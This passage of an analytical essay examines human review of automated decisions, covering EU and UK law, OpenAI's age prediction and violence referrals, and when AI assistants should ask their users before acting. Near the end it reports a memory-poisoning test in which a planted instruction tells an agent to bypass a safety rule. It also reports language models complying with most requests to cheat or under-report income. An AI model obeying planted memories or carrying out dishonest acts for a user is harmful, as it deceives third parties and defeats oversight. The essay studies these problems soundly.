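The change weakens the protection but also reduces the incentive to pretend that a human made the decision. A UK employer can automate its rejections openly and provide the safeguards, or it can have someone properly consider every candidate. The ICO accepts either approach, but not a process in which a manager considers only the green candidates while the red ones get neither a real review nor the safeguards.

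Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Deployers have separate duties, including assigning oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

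The high-risk list includes systems for recruiting, managing workers and assessing creditworthiness, but not for detecting financial fraud. A developer can argue that a listed system isn't high-risk because it does only minor preparatory work, but not if the system profiles people. A lender using a system that does so therefore can't avoid Article 14 by adding a loan officer to the process. However, the system could have a well-designed override that the officer never uses.

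The duty was due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026. An amendment postponed it to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, according to *The Digital Omnibus*, a summary by the law firm NautaDutilh. Until the duty applies, Article 22 remains the main EU rule on human involvement in decisions about loans and jobs.

California's privacy agency adopted rules on automated technology used for significant decisions about matters such as lending, housing, education, jobs and health care. Businesses that already use it for these decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. The final rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces a human decision-maker, meaning that the business uses the output without human involvement. An earlier draft also covered technology that substantially facilitated a human's decision.

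To count as involved under California's rules, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. These conditions resemble the European ones, but a business that meets them falls outside the rules, however strongly the score influenced its reviewer. California has no equivalent of SCHUFA that would make the rules apply to the score itself.

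### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission also proposed changing Article 22, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Article 22 would no longer be framed as a right but as a list of conditions under which a company may make solely automated decisions. The conditions would remain contract, law and explicit consent, but the contract condition would become easier to meet. European regulators have held that automation is not "necessary" for a contract if a less intrusive method would work. Under the proposal, a lender could rely on the contract even if a human could have made the same decision.

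EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would move Article 22 away from "a prohibition with limited exceptions". The Commission's version would also give lenders less reason to use nominal reviewers to pass off automated decisions as human ones, since they could automate most loan decisions openly. But applicants would lose some of their protection against automation.

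The member states were not persuaded, at least at first. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that the change to Article 22 had disappeared from a draft of their first compromise text. They agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, expects the talks to cover the definition of personal data, the training of AI and cookies. NautaDutilh said the European Parliament's position on the data rules was still outstanding. Article 22 keeps its original wording unless the Parliament and the member states agree to change it.

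### What an official must know before signing

A reviewer may meet the test for meaningful involvement and still know very little about the system that advises her. Article 22C does not protect someone when an official was meaningfully involved, even if AI strongly influenced the result. But the official still has a duty to inform herself properly. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that this duty extends to the AI, so UK public law already addresses the problem for government decisions.

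The duty comes from a dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council decided to keep its selective grammar schools, and the education secretary ordered it to go ahead with an earlier plan to replace them. The secretary doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers had threatened not to cooperate. But he had never established whether the council could manage without their help. In the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, Lord Diplock considered whether the secretary had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it, and concluded that he had not.

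Huq applies the second part to AI. An official who relies substantially on a recommendation should inquire into both the facts of the case and whether the system is suitable and reliable. How thoroughly she must inquire depends on the statute and on how heavily she relies on the system. Suppose a benefits officer sees a claim marked as probable fraud. She could read the whole file and still not know that the tool is wrong about most self-employed claimants. On Huq's argument, the authority should have found this out before letting her rely on the tool.

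The standard is hard for a claimant to meet. How much to investigate is mainly the authority's decision, and a court steps in only if no reasonable authority could have thought that it knew enough. Huq cites the legal scholar Paul Craig, who doubts that this is strict enough for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq would keep the existing standard. If an authority relies heavily on a system, information about the system's reliability may become so central that a decision made without it is irrational. This seems a sensible extension of the case law, but it remains an argument, and it would help only people challenging a public authority's decision, not an applicant refused by a private bank.

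In *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025), a lecture to government lawyers, the UK Supreme Court judge Lord Sales reached similar conclusions from other rules of public law. He said that an official with discretion must consider each case on its merits and may not hand the decision to someone else. An official who follows an algorithm unthinkingly could break both rules. Sales thought a public body might lawfully use AI if the official had the authority and competence to change the decision, had considered all the relevant data, and had exercised more than token oversight. These conditions are almost exactly the data protection test, though a judge's lecture does not bind any court.

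Sales also proposes that courts check whether the official considered how accurate the system is in live use, how certain the link is between its inputs and its prediction, and how much weight to give facts outside the model. Few of the reviewers described so far could have answered all three questions.

### Does the word "solely" reward nominal reviewers?

A deployer that wants to avoid Article 22 can employ reviewers who consider each case or reviewers who only appear to. The second kind is much cheaper, because reviewing 1,000 refusals takes 250 hours at 15 minutes each but about four hours at 15 seconds each. An applicant can't tell which kind she got. The law therefore seems to reward deployers for using the reviewers who do the least. This is a legal version of Ben Green's complaint that human review legitimises flawed algorithms.

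In its 2025 paper, the EDPS borrowed the term "quasi-automation" for decisions in which a human formally decides but in practice accepts the system's output. Where reviewers rely heavily on recommendations, it proposed "a presumption of automation by default", under which the deployer would treat the system as if it acted alone and organise effective oversight. It also adopted four conditions for effective oversight from researchers led by Sarah Sterz. The reviewer needs a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, the freedom to override, and intentions that fit the role.

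The presumption is attractive, but it applies only where reviewers rely heavily on the system. A deployer with nominal reviewers will deny that they do, so someone still has to prove that reliance. The EDPS also wrote that it was not offering a legal interpretation and did not claim that systems which only make recommendations are automated decision-making systems.

The EDPS followed with a more practical paper in May 2026, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. It is a self-assessment for EU institutions, though the law firm DLA Piper considers it useful well beyond them. Its first part covers any system whose decisions or recommendations may affect people, so an institution can't skip it on the grounds that a human signed the decision. The checklist recommends two independent reviewers for decisions with legal or other serious effects, and periodic tests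 of how staff decide without the system.

The second part applies to people who supervise a system and can intervene. They should have a workload limit for each shift and the power to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. The institution should record and analyse every override, plant errors to see whether reviewers notice them, and audit a sample of decisions, perhaps 10%.

The EDPS suggests tracking how often reviewers override the system, but this measure could mislead. The EDPS also warns that a system which needs frequent intervention is not fit for use. If managers set a target for overrides, staff could meet it by changing decisions that were right. Testing whether reviewers catch planted errors is a better way to measure their performance.

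The EDPS states that the checklist is not a formal compliance tool and does not settle when the law requires oversight.

The objection is stronger as a criticism of how the law is enforced than of the law as written. Regulators have rejected token reviewers since 2018, the ICO did not treat the manager's click as decisive, and under SCHUFA the score itself can be a decision. But enforcement can be slow. The French drivers complained in 2020 and the fine came in 2026, even though the AP did not have to judge the quality of a review. To do that, a regulator would need evidence of what reviewers saw, how long they took and what they changed.

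The GDPR already requires companies to demonstrate that they comply with it, so a regulator could ask a lender for such records and treat the refusals as automated if the lender has none. That would give the lender a reason to keep the logs the checklist recommends. The employers the ICO examined could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too much on the scores.

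## How AI companies act on predictions of users' age and dangerousness

OpenAI relies on software alone to decide which ChatGPT users to treat as under 18, though an adult wrongly treated as a minor can prove their age afterwards. When software flags a user as possibly violent, staff decide whether to ban the account and whether to tell the police.

### How ChatGPT predicts age

OpenAI began introducing age prediction in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals the software uses: how long the account has existed, when the user is usually active, patterns of use over time, and the age the user gave. The help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics the user talks about. A prediction can override the date of birth someone entered at sign-up. When OpenAI is not confident about a user's age or has incomplete information, its policy is to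 "default to a safer experience".

When OpenAI's software predicts that a user is a minor, the user gets ChatGPT for Teens, which launched in August 2026. It is the same app with settings that reduce gore, dangerous viral challenges, content that promotes extreme beauty standards, and sexual, romantic or violent role play. It also limits some features and shows no ads. Users keep their accounts and can still ask questions.

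The 34-year-old teacher who asks about school algebra in the evenings could lose the adult version because of both her topics and her hours. Under the current policy, if a new prediction moves her out of that version, she gets an email and a prompt to verify her age. She does this through an outside company, Persona, which asks for a live selfie, a photo of an identity document, or both, depending on the country. According to OpenAI's help page, Persona deletes the images within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age prediction. Once Persona confirms that she is an adult, OpenAI restores the adult version and stops predicting her age.

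Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s* describes this verification as an appeals process. An identity document can settle the appeal, but a selfie alone apparently replaces one estimate of the user's age with another, based on the user's face. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults the software had tagged as teenagers worried that verifying their age would compromise their privacy. They can refuse to verify, but they then stay in the teen version.

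If the software mistakes the teacher for a minor, she therefore either spends a few minutes submitting a photo of her face or loses access to some content. This is a fairly good case for letting software act alone, because the mistake is usually easy to reverse. But appeals don't correct the opposite mistake, because a 14-year-old whom the software takes for an adult loses the protections and has no reason to complain.

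### How often the prediction is wrong

*OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* (The Decoder), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI's age-prediction system at times mistook about 12% of minors for adults. With about 100 million users under 18 each week, that would be about 12 million people. The 12% figure dates from before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, so the system may have improved since.

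OpenAI could misclassify fewer minors as adults by treating more users of uncertain age as minors, but it would then misclassify more adults. ChatGPT has over a billion weekly users. If about 900 million of them are adults, each percentage point of error among adults puts 9 million people in the teen version.

Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), an assessment by a US children's advocacy group, tested whether the system would detect minors using adult accounts. Testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds, then posed as young teenagers. Over seven days, they entered about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, on topics such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. The system did not move any of the accounts to the teen version, even when the testers wrote that they were 13.

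ChatGPT's language model acknowledged that the user was 13 and adapted its answers to a child. But the separate age prediction that controls the safeguards still classified her as an adult, so the product had two conflicting profiles of her.

A week may be too short to test software that looks at patterns over time, and a few invented users aren't enough to estimate an error rate. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's stated default, under which these accounts should have moved to the teen version if the company had too little information about them. Perhaps the software gave the stated age of 19 more weight than everything the testers wrote.

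Placing users in the right version doesn't guarantee good protection either. Common Sense Media ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after the August launch and rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s. ChatGPT consistently refused explicit sexual role play. But on 201 prompts that psychiatrists judged to warrant a crisis resource, the share of answers that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, while the share that encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen settings may not explain either change.

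The teen version can also alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's. Testers received no alerts from more than a dozen new accounts, although every conversation explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. Tests that ran for weeks produced four alerts. OpenAI told Common Sense Media that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and some of the new accounts had not been linked that long. The group still concludes that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is, although four alerts are limited evidence for this.

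More alerts would not always be better. One of the invented teenagers lived with an abusive father and told ChatGPT that he would kill her if it contacted him. An alert about her suicidal thoughts would have been accurate and could still have put her in danger.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to a letter from OpenAI's vice president of global policy to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026), staff then reviewed the account to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not refer it to the police because they "did not identify credible and imminent planning", the threshold for referral at the time.

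Van Rootselaar opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but it did not catch her.

On 10 February 2026, according to the authorities, she killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at the local secondary school, and then herself. She was 18. About two dozen other people were injured. OpenAI found the second account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police.

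Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the earlier ban within two weeks of the shooting. In her letter of 26 February, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria for referral more flexible "several months ago". They now allow for users who pose an imminent risk but never discuss the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT. Mental health and behavioural experts help to assess difficult cases. She wrote that, under these criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June.

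Global News asked OpenAI exactly when the criteria had changed and did not get an answer. If OpenAI changed them before the shooting, it could have applied them to accounts it had already banned. O'Leary does not say whether it did. In April, chief executive Sam Altman apologised to the town, writing, "I am deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement," as quoted in NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026).

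On OpenAI's account, which differs from the plaintiffs', the reviewers may have applied the rule correctly, but the rule was too strict. They would then be like a loan officer who correctly refuses an applicant at 12% because the lender set its limit at 10%.

### What the plaintiffs allege

Seven lawsuits followed in a San Francisco federal court in April, and people who had been at the school filed 30 more in September. The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI and Altman of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooting. The Province of British Columbia is now a plaintiff too, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

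In the September complaints, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators considered Van Rootselaar a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. They allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. The claim about who decided is made "on information and belief", meaning the plaintiffs believe it but lack direct knowledge.

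*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, calling it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved. Kwon said the investigators report to him, and he denied that politics or public relations play any part. In the remarks Bond quotes, Kwon does not say whether the investigators recommended a referral. If they did, the people who had read the chats saw the danger but lacked the authority to act on it.

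The plaintiffs also blame ChatGPT's answers, alleging that GPT-4o, the model she used, elaborated on violent thoughts instead of challenging them, and that updates in autumn 2025 made it easier for her to get violent content. OpenAI disputes this and accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. Bot Mutiny reports that, by the company's count, ChatGPT refused over 1,800 of her requests and suggested professional help more than 500 times. The refusals could help either side, because they suggest both that the safeguards often worked and that OpenAI's software had reacted to her messages many hundreds of times. A court would need to know how many of them came after the ban to judge what the company could have learned from them.

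None of these allegations has reached trial. In September, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the cases, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the chat logs sealed. She ordered their release on 8 December, with narrow redactions for material such as instructions for making weapons (Faisal (2026), in *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*). In an unredacted filing made public on 7 December, OpenAI argues that it had no legal duty to report Van Rootselaar. Its request to dismiss the cases was still pending.

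### An alleged stalker's account

In another lawsuit, a woman suing as Jane Doe says that OpenAI suspended the account of her former boyfriend, a dangerous man, and then restored it. Most of the story comes from the *Complaint* (2026) by Edelson PC, a law firm that also represents Tumbler Ridge families. The complaint relies partly on emails between the man and OpenAI, on which he had copied Doe. She had no direct access to his chats when she sued.

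On 28 August 2025, OpenAI told him it was closing his account for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed, and OpenAI rejected the appeal the same day "after carefully reviewing" the account. The next day, OpenAI restored his access and wrote that it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account. The complaint attributes the reversal to a human member of the safety team, but the emails quoted there do not show who or what made either decision.

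Doe alleges that he used ChatGPT to write dozens of fake psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues. In November she reported him to OpenAI. The company called her report "extremely serious and troubling", but she says she heard nothing more. Police arrested him in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial.

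Doe sued in April. OpenAI said it first learned of the situation on 8 April and suspended the account that day, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). That claim is hard to reconcile with the reply to her November report. A California judge ordered the company to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May.

The complaint calls the reversal inexcusable because the account contained chats titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". But Doe knows of those titles from a screenshot that the man sent her around 25 September, four weeks after OpenAI restored the account, so the chats may not have existed when the reviewer looked. The second title may also be less sinister than it sounds. The law professor Eugene Volokh guesses in *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (The Volokh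 Conspiracy, 2026) that it refers to the man's theory that sleep apnoea in pregnant women suffocates the fetus. The complaint lists a document on that subject among his files.

The flag may have been wrong about weapons even if the man was dangerous. The later charges concern threats and an assault, and a person can threaten to bomb a building without having a bomb. A reviewer who checks only whether the "Mass Casualty Weapons" label is right could clear someone who is dangerous in another way.

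OpenAI upheld the ban and then withdrew it within about a day, so one of the two decisions was a mistake. Either the reversal gave a dangerous user access to ChatGPT again, or the first review had confirmed a false positive. If people made both decisions, human review failed either way. Lawsuits mostly expose the first kind of failure, because a harmless user who loses an account rarely makes the news.

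### Why most flagged users are harmless

Dangerous users are a very small share of the people a company screens. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot has 100 million users and 1,000 of them are planning serious violence. A classifier flags 90% of the dangerous users and 0.1% of the harmless ones. Reviewers then read every flagged account and refer 80% of the flagged dangerous users and 5% of the flagged harmless ones to the police.

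| Stage | Dangerous users | Harmless users | Share who are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 900 | 99,999 | 0.9% |
| Referred by reviewers | 720 | 5,000 | 12.6% |

The classifier produces 100,899 flags, and more than 99% of them are wrong, although it misjudges only one harmless user in 1,000. The general formula for the share of referrals that are correct is:

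*Dct* / (*Dct* + *Hfu*)

*D* is the number of dangerous users and *H* is the number of harmless ones. The classifier flags a share *c* of the dangerous users and *f* of the harmless ones, and reviewers refer a share *t* of the correct flags and *u* of the false ones. Because *H* is about 100,000 times as large as *D*, the classifier makes far more false flags than correct ones even when *f* is tiny.

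Human review raises the share of correct cases from 0.9% to 12.6%, but seven out of eight referrals still send the police to a harmless person. The classifier misses 100 dangerous users and the reviewers dismiss another 180, so 280 go unreported.

Reviewing the flags for five minutes each would take about 8,400 hours, which five full-time reviewers could handle if the flags arrived over a year. Spending half an hour on each would take about 30 reviewers, which a company with 100 million users could probably afford. More time would help only if the reviewers could find information the classifier hadn't already used, and a transcript often can't show whether someone is planning an attack or writing a novel about one.

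The share of referrals that are correct depends heavily on how many users are dangerous, which nobody knows. If 10,000 users were dangerous instead of 1,000, and the error rates stayed the same, 59% of referrals would be correct.

False positives are less of a problem when predicting age than when predicting dangerousness, because being under 18 is common. If about 100 million of a billion users are minors, and the software recognises 88% of them and misjudges 1% of adults, then 91% of the users it puts in the teen version really are minors. This is one reason it makes sense for software to act without human review on age but not on dangerousness. The other is that an adult mistaken for a minor can show an identity document, whereas no document proves that someone isn't planning an attack.

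### When to tell the police

With a looser standard, reviewers in the invented example might refer 95% of the dangerous users and 15% of the harmless users whom the classifier flagged. They would then refer 135 more dangerous users and 10,000 more harmless ones, or about 74 additional harmless users for each additional dangerous one. With a stricter standard, those rates might be 50% and 1%. Then 31% of referrals would be correct, but reviewers would not refer 550 of the 1,000 dangerous users.

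The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs argue that OpenAI's knowledge obliged it to act. Its staff had read the conversations and considered them serious enough for a ban. OpenAI replies that it does not have the special duty of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. It makes a similar argument about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University and adds that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The claim that it could not have known is harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, because OpenAI staff had reviewed the account.

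The comparison with a therapist favours OpenAI in some respects. A therapist knows her patients and can ask them what they mean, while a reviewer sees a stranger's transcript. OpenAI's old threshold also required only credible and imminent planning, not certainty about a named victim. But Doe was identifiable and contacted the company herself, so the comparison helps OpenAI less in her case. Her report was evidence from outside the chats, so the low odds that apply to a classifier's flags don't apply to it. A company could reasonably act sooner on a report from a named victim than on a flag alone.

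A duty that depends on what a company knows also gives the company an incentive not to look. A chatbot company that never reviewed conversations would have known nothing about Van Rootselaar. Tim Marple, who used to work on OpenAI's investigations team, wants laws that require companies to report violent threats. Such laws would take the decision whether to report away from companies, but companies would still have an incentive not to look for threats unless the laws also required them to.

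The main argument for a high threshold is the harm to people whom reviewers refer by mistake. Police, possibly armed, might arrive at the home of someone who was writing a thriller or describing unwanted violent thoughts. The visit itself could endanger a person in a mental health crisis. In the invented example, reviewers mistakenly refer 5,000 people. Few of them could challenge the referral beforehand, because warning them could defeat its purpose.

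Monitoring may also make people less candid. A user who expects the police to read her messages may stop telling a chatbot about violent or suicidal thoughts, and then it can't encourage her to get help. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told NPR that overly strict regulation could make chatbots less useful to the people who need them. Some users already object to people reading their chats. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action that accuses OpenAI of misleading users about their privacy. OpenAI also faces lawsuits for not acting on what reviewers read.

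There is little direct evidence on candour, but one detail from the Tumbler Ridge case suggests that strict treatment can drive a user elsewhere. OpenAI says that after a series of safety responses, Van Rootselaar complained about the new version of ChatGPT and wrote that she would use other AI tools. Her use then fell by more than 90%, according to *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. This account covers one user and comes from a company defending itself in court. If it is accurate, the safeguards may have moved her to a service that watched her less closely, which is also a risk when a company bans a user without a referral.

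Volokh sees no free speech objection to OpenAI choosing to close an account, but thinks the court order that kept the man in Doe's case off ChatGPT raises serious concerns under the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction. The man was not a party to the case and had no chance to speak at the hearing.

OpenAI's looser criteria seem right for an account like the one it banned in June 2025. According to IT之家, employees had debated whether to call the police, and an expert should at least review a case that staff disagree about. But the same criteria will also send the police to more harmless people, and outsiders can't judge this tradeoff without numbers. O'Leary promised transparency about reports to law enforcement. To be useful, this would have to include how many accounts the software flagged, how many of those staff referred, and how many referrals involved a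 real threat. OpenAI would have to get the last figure from the police, who could not always tell whether a person they visited would otherwise have attacked someone.

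## Assistants that act on what they predict the user wants

An assistant that spends a user's money or sends messages in her name also acts on predictions about her. It can usually ask her first. Whether it should depends on what she has already allowed, how likely the assistant is to be right, and how much a mistake would harm her.

### Instructions, permissions and predictions

An assistant can base an action on an instruction, a standing permission or a prediction. An *instruction* is a request for a particular action, such as "Book the 6 a.m. departure to Lyon." A *standing permission* covers future actions of a certain kind, such as "Buy any refundable ticket under €150 without asking me." A *prediction* is the assistant's estimate of what the user would choose, based on its user model.

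Even a clear instruction leaves some details for an assistant to predict. A user who writes "Book travel to Lyon for Tuesday's meeting" hasn't mentioned the departure time, the seat or the fare, and an assistant that asked about all of them would save her little work. When it guesses these details, it is still carrying out a task she gave it. But if it reads her calendar, concludes that she ought to attend the meeting and buys a ticket, it is acting without any request from her.

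If an assistant buys a ticket because it correctly predicts that the user would have bought the same one, she still hasn't authorised the purchase. People authorise things by doing something, such as saying yes or setting a spending limit, and they can withdraw their permission later. A prediction requires nothing from the user, who may not know it exists and can't withdraw it. A neighbour who is sure that she would lend him her car still has to ask. If accuracy were enough, any company with good data about her could spend her money, and she would have less control over her own affairs as predictions improved.

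She might also answer differently when asked, because she can learn something new from the question, such as that the ticket is non-refundable. An emergency can justify acting without her agreement, but the prediction then only helps to choose between the available actions.

An assistant with memory can mistake a prediction for a permission. If a user approves four cheap tickets in a row, the assistant may store the note "User approves cheap tickets" and later treat it as a standing permission, even though the user approved only those four. To avoid this, a developer could store the permissions a user gives separately from the assistant's conclusions about that user.

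### When an assistant should ask

Suppose an assistant has the authority to book travel and predicts which ticket its user wants. It is right with probability *p*, and a wrong ticket costs her *L*. If it books without asking, the expected cost of a mistake is (1 − *p*)*L*. A question costs her *c* in time and attention, and her answer prevents the mistake. The assistant should therefore ask when:

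(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*

With *p* = 0.95 and *c* = 1, the assistant should act when a mistake would cause a loss of 10, because the expected loss is 0.5. It should ask when a mistake would cause a loss of 1,000, because the expected loss is 50. Acting and asking are equally good when *L* = *c* / (1 − *p*), which is 20 here. For the assistant to act without asking when the loss would be 1,000, it would have to be right at least 99.9% of the time.

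The rule applies only to actions the user has authorised. An assistant without permission to spend money should ask first, even if it is 99.9% sure the user would say yes.

The rule is weak because the assistant has to estimate *p* from the same profile that produced the prediction. Suppose it estimates that it is right 95% of the time, but the true figure is 60%. At *L* = 10, the expected loss is 4, so it should have asked. The faulty profile made the question look unnecessary, so the assistant missed an answer that could have exposed the fault. If it had asked the traveller to Lyon, she would have said that her employer was paying.

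With these numbers, false confidence does the most harm when *L* is between 2.5 and 20, because the assistant fails to ask when it should. Below 2.5 it should act, and above 20 it should ask, whether *p* is 0.95 or 0.6. The middle range could include many everyday purchases and messages, which are too small for the assistant to ask about but large enough for repeated mistakes to add up.

A developer could reduce this problem by having the assistant ask about a small random sample of the actions it would otherwise take alone. Out of 20 such bookings, the user would correct about one if the assistant was right 95% of the time, and about eight if it was right only 60% of the time. An assistant can also lower *L* instead of relying on a high *p*, for example by choosing a refundable ticket or holding a seat until she has seen the booking.

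Approvals are a less reliable sign of what a user wants than corrections are, because a user who taps "yes" without reading approves wrong predictions as readily as right ones. An assistant that learns from those approvals would become more confident in its predictions and ask for approval even less often.

Too many trivial questions can also make the important ones less effective by making her inattentive. If she catches only a share *d* of mistakes when asked, asking is worthwhile only when (1 − *p*)*dL* > *c*. If she catches half of them, the loss above which asking is worthwhile doubles from 20 to 40 in the example.

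### Remembering how much a user wants to be asked

People differ in how often they want an assistant to consult them. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, trained a small model to take this into account. Safety Sentry is a *guard model*, which checks each action an AI agent proposes before the agent carries it out. It chooses whether to execute the action, ask the user or refuse.

The researchers had an agent carry out office tasks on nine business services, including email, health records and a password manager. Two language models labelled the right decision at each step, and the researchers settled disagreements and checked the whole test set.

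Some tasks included a remembered profile of the user. A cautious user wanted to confirm irreversible operations, while a permissive one had already approved recurring routine work. The agent could therefore be right to ask one user before taking an action and to take the same action for the other without asking. A third kind of profile simulated an attack in which someone had planted a memory containing an instruction to bypass a safety rule.

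Safety Sentry made the right decision in 91.0% of all test cases. It asked about 5.1% of the actions that it should simply have executed, and executed 5.0% of those that it should have asked about. The researchers also tested pairs of cases that differed only in whether the model had the user's profile, and in which the profile changed the right decision:

| Model | Accuracy without the profile | Accuracy with the profile |
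|---|---|---|
| Safety Sentry | 88.4% | 87.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.6% | 52.2% |

The comparison favours Safety Sentry because it had trained on thousands of examples labelled by the same method. On an email service absent from its training, its lead over Claude Opus 4.7 shrank to 4.5 percentage points (85.4% against 80.8%). Still, the drop in the other models' accuracy suggests that giving a general-purpose model a user's preferences is not enough to make it ask at the right times.

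A deployer can adjust how often Safety Sentry asks. Unless refusal is the most probable decision, the model compares its probabilities for executing (*p*_E) and asking (*p*_A):

*q* = *p*_E / (*p*_E + *p*_A)

It takes the action if *q* reaches a threshold, and otherwise asks. Chen and colleagues' "balanced" threshold was 0.78 for the password manager and 0.38 for a ticketing service. They chose these thresholds to minimise the sum of two error rates, which treats asking needlessly as being as bad as failing to ask when needed. Under the cost rule, an assistant acts when *p* is at least 1 − *c*/*L*. If *q* is an accurate probability, a threshold of 0.78 is right only when a wrong action is about 4.5 times as bad as a question. That ratio seems far too low for software that holds a company's passwords, so a deployer would do better to set the threshold from how bad wrong actions and questions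 actually are.

When the researchers tested Safety Sentry with contradictory or outdated memories in the user's profile, its accuracy fell from 87% to 81%, and the share of actions it executed when it should have asked rose from 5.7% to 12%. The test had only 100 cases, but the result is in the direction that the cost rule predicts, because a remembered permission that is no longer valid still makes the system less likely to ask.

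Most of these profiles contained explicit statements in the user's voice, so they were closer to standing permissions than to predictions. The results show that a model can learn to follow such statements, but not that an assistant could safely infer from someone's behaviour that she is relaxed about risk and then ask her less. The labels also record what the annotators thought was right, and no real users judged whether they had wanted to be asked.

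### What people leave unsaid when they delegate

A vague instruction leaves more for the assistant to predict, and it may correctly predict things the user would accept but wouldn't ask for. In experiments published in *Nature*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people ask for more cheating when they don't have to do so explicitly (*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*).

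Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned between 1 and 6 US cents for each, depending on the number reported, so they could earn more if the report was higher than the actual roll. In the first study, 597 people either reported the numbers themselves or delegated the reports to a simple program in one of three ways. Some delegators wrote a rule for each possible roll, such as "if it is a 2, report a 2". Others chose one of three sets of examples from which the program would learn. The remaining delegators set a dial with seven positions between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

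| Method of reporting | Share of participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules | About 75% |
| Chose training examples | About 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | About 15% |

A second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results. Köbis and colleagues think delegation made people more comfortable with cheating because they could get the program to lie without telling it to.

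Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so if everyone had set it at random, 14% of participants would still have been classed as honest. Some of the drop may therefore come from careless choices. The main findings also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported, but random settings would have raised those too. The 75% for explicit rules is easier to interpret, because writing a rule such as "if it is a 2, report a 6" is a deliberate choice.

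In a later study, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language. They classed about a quarter of their own instructions as asking for some cheating, and there was no clear sign that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked people to. But the models complied more often than people did. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed 98% of the requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 followed 79%. In a similar experiment, participants could under-report income to avoid a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross, and the models followed about 60% of such requests. Human agents followed only about 25% to 40% across the two experiments, although they lost money by refusing.

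The models are now old and the stakes were a few cents, but the reports that people wanted to avoid writing are a problem for any assistant that acts on predicted wishes. A user might tell her assistant to get the cheapest ticket to Lyon, and it might correctly predict that she wouldn't mind if it falsely claimed a student discount for her. The cost rule would allow this because *L* includes her losses but not the railway's. An assistant therefore needs limits that don't depend on its user's preferences. In Safety Sentry, for example, the deployer's threshold can't override refusals.

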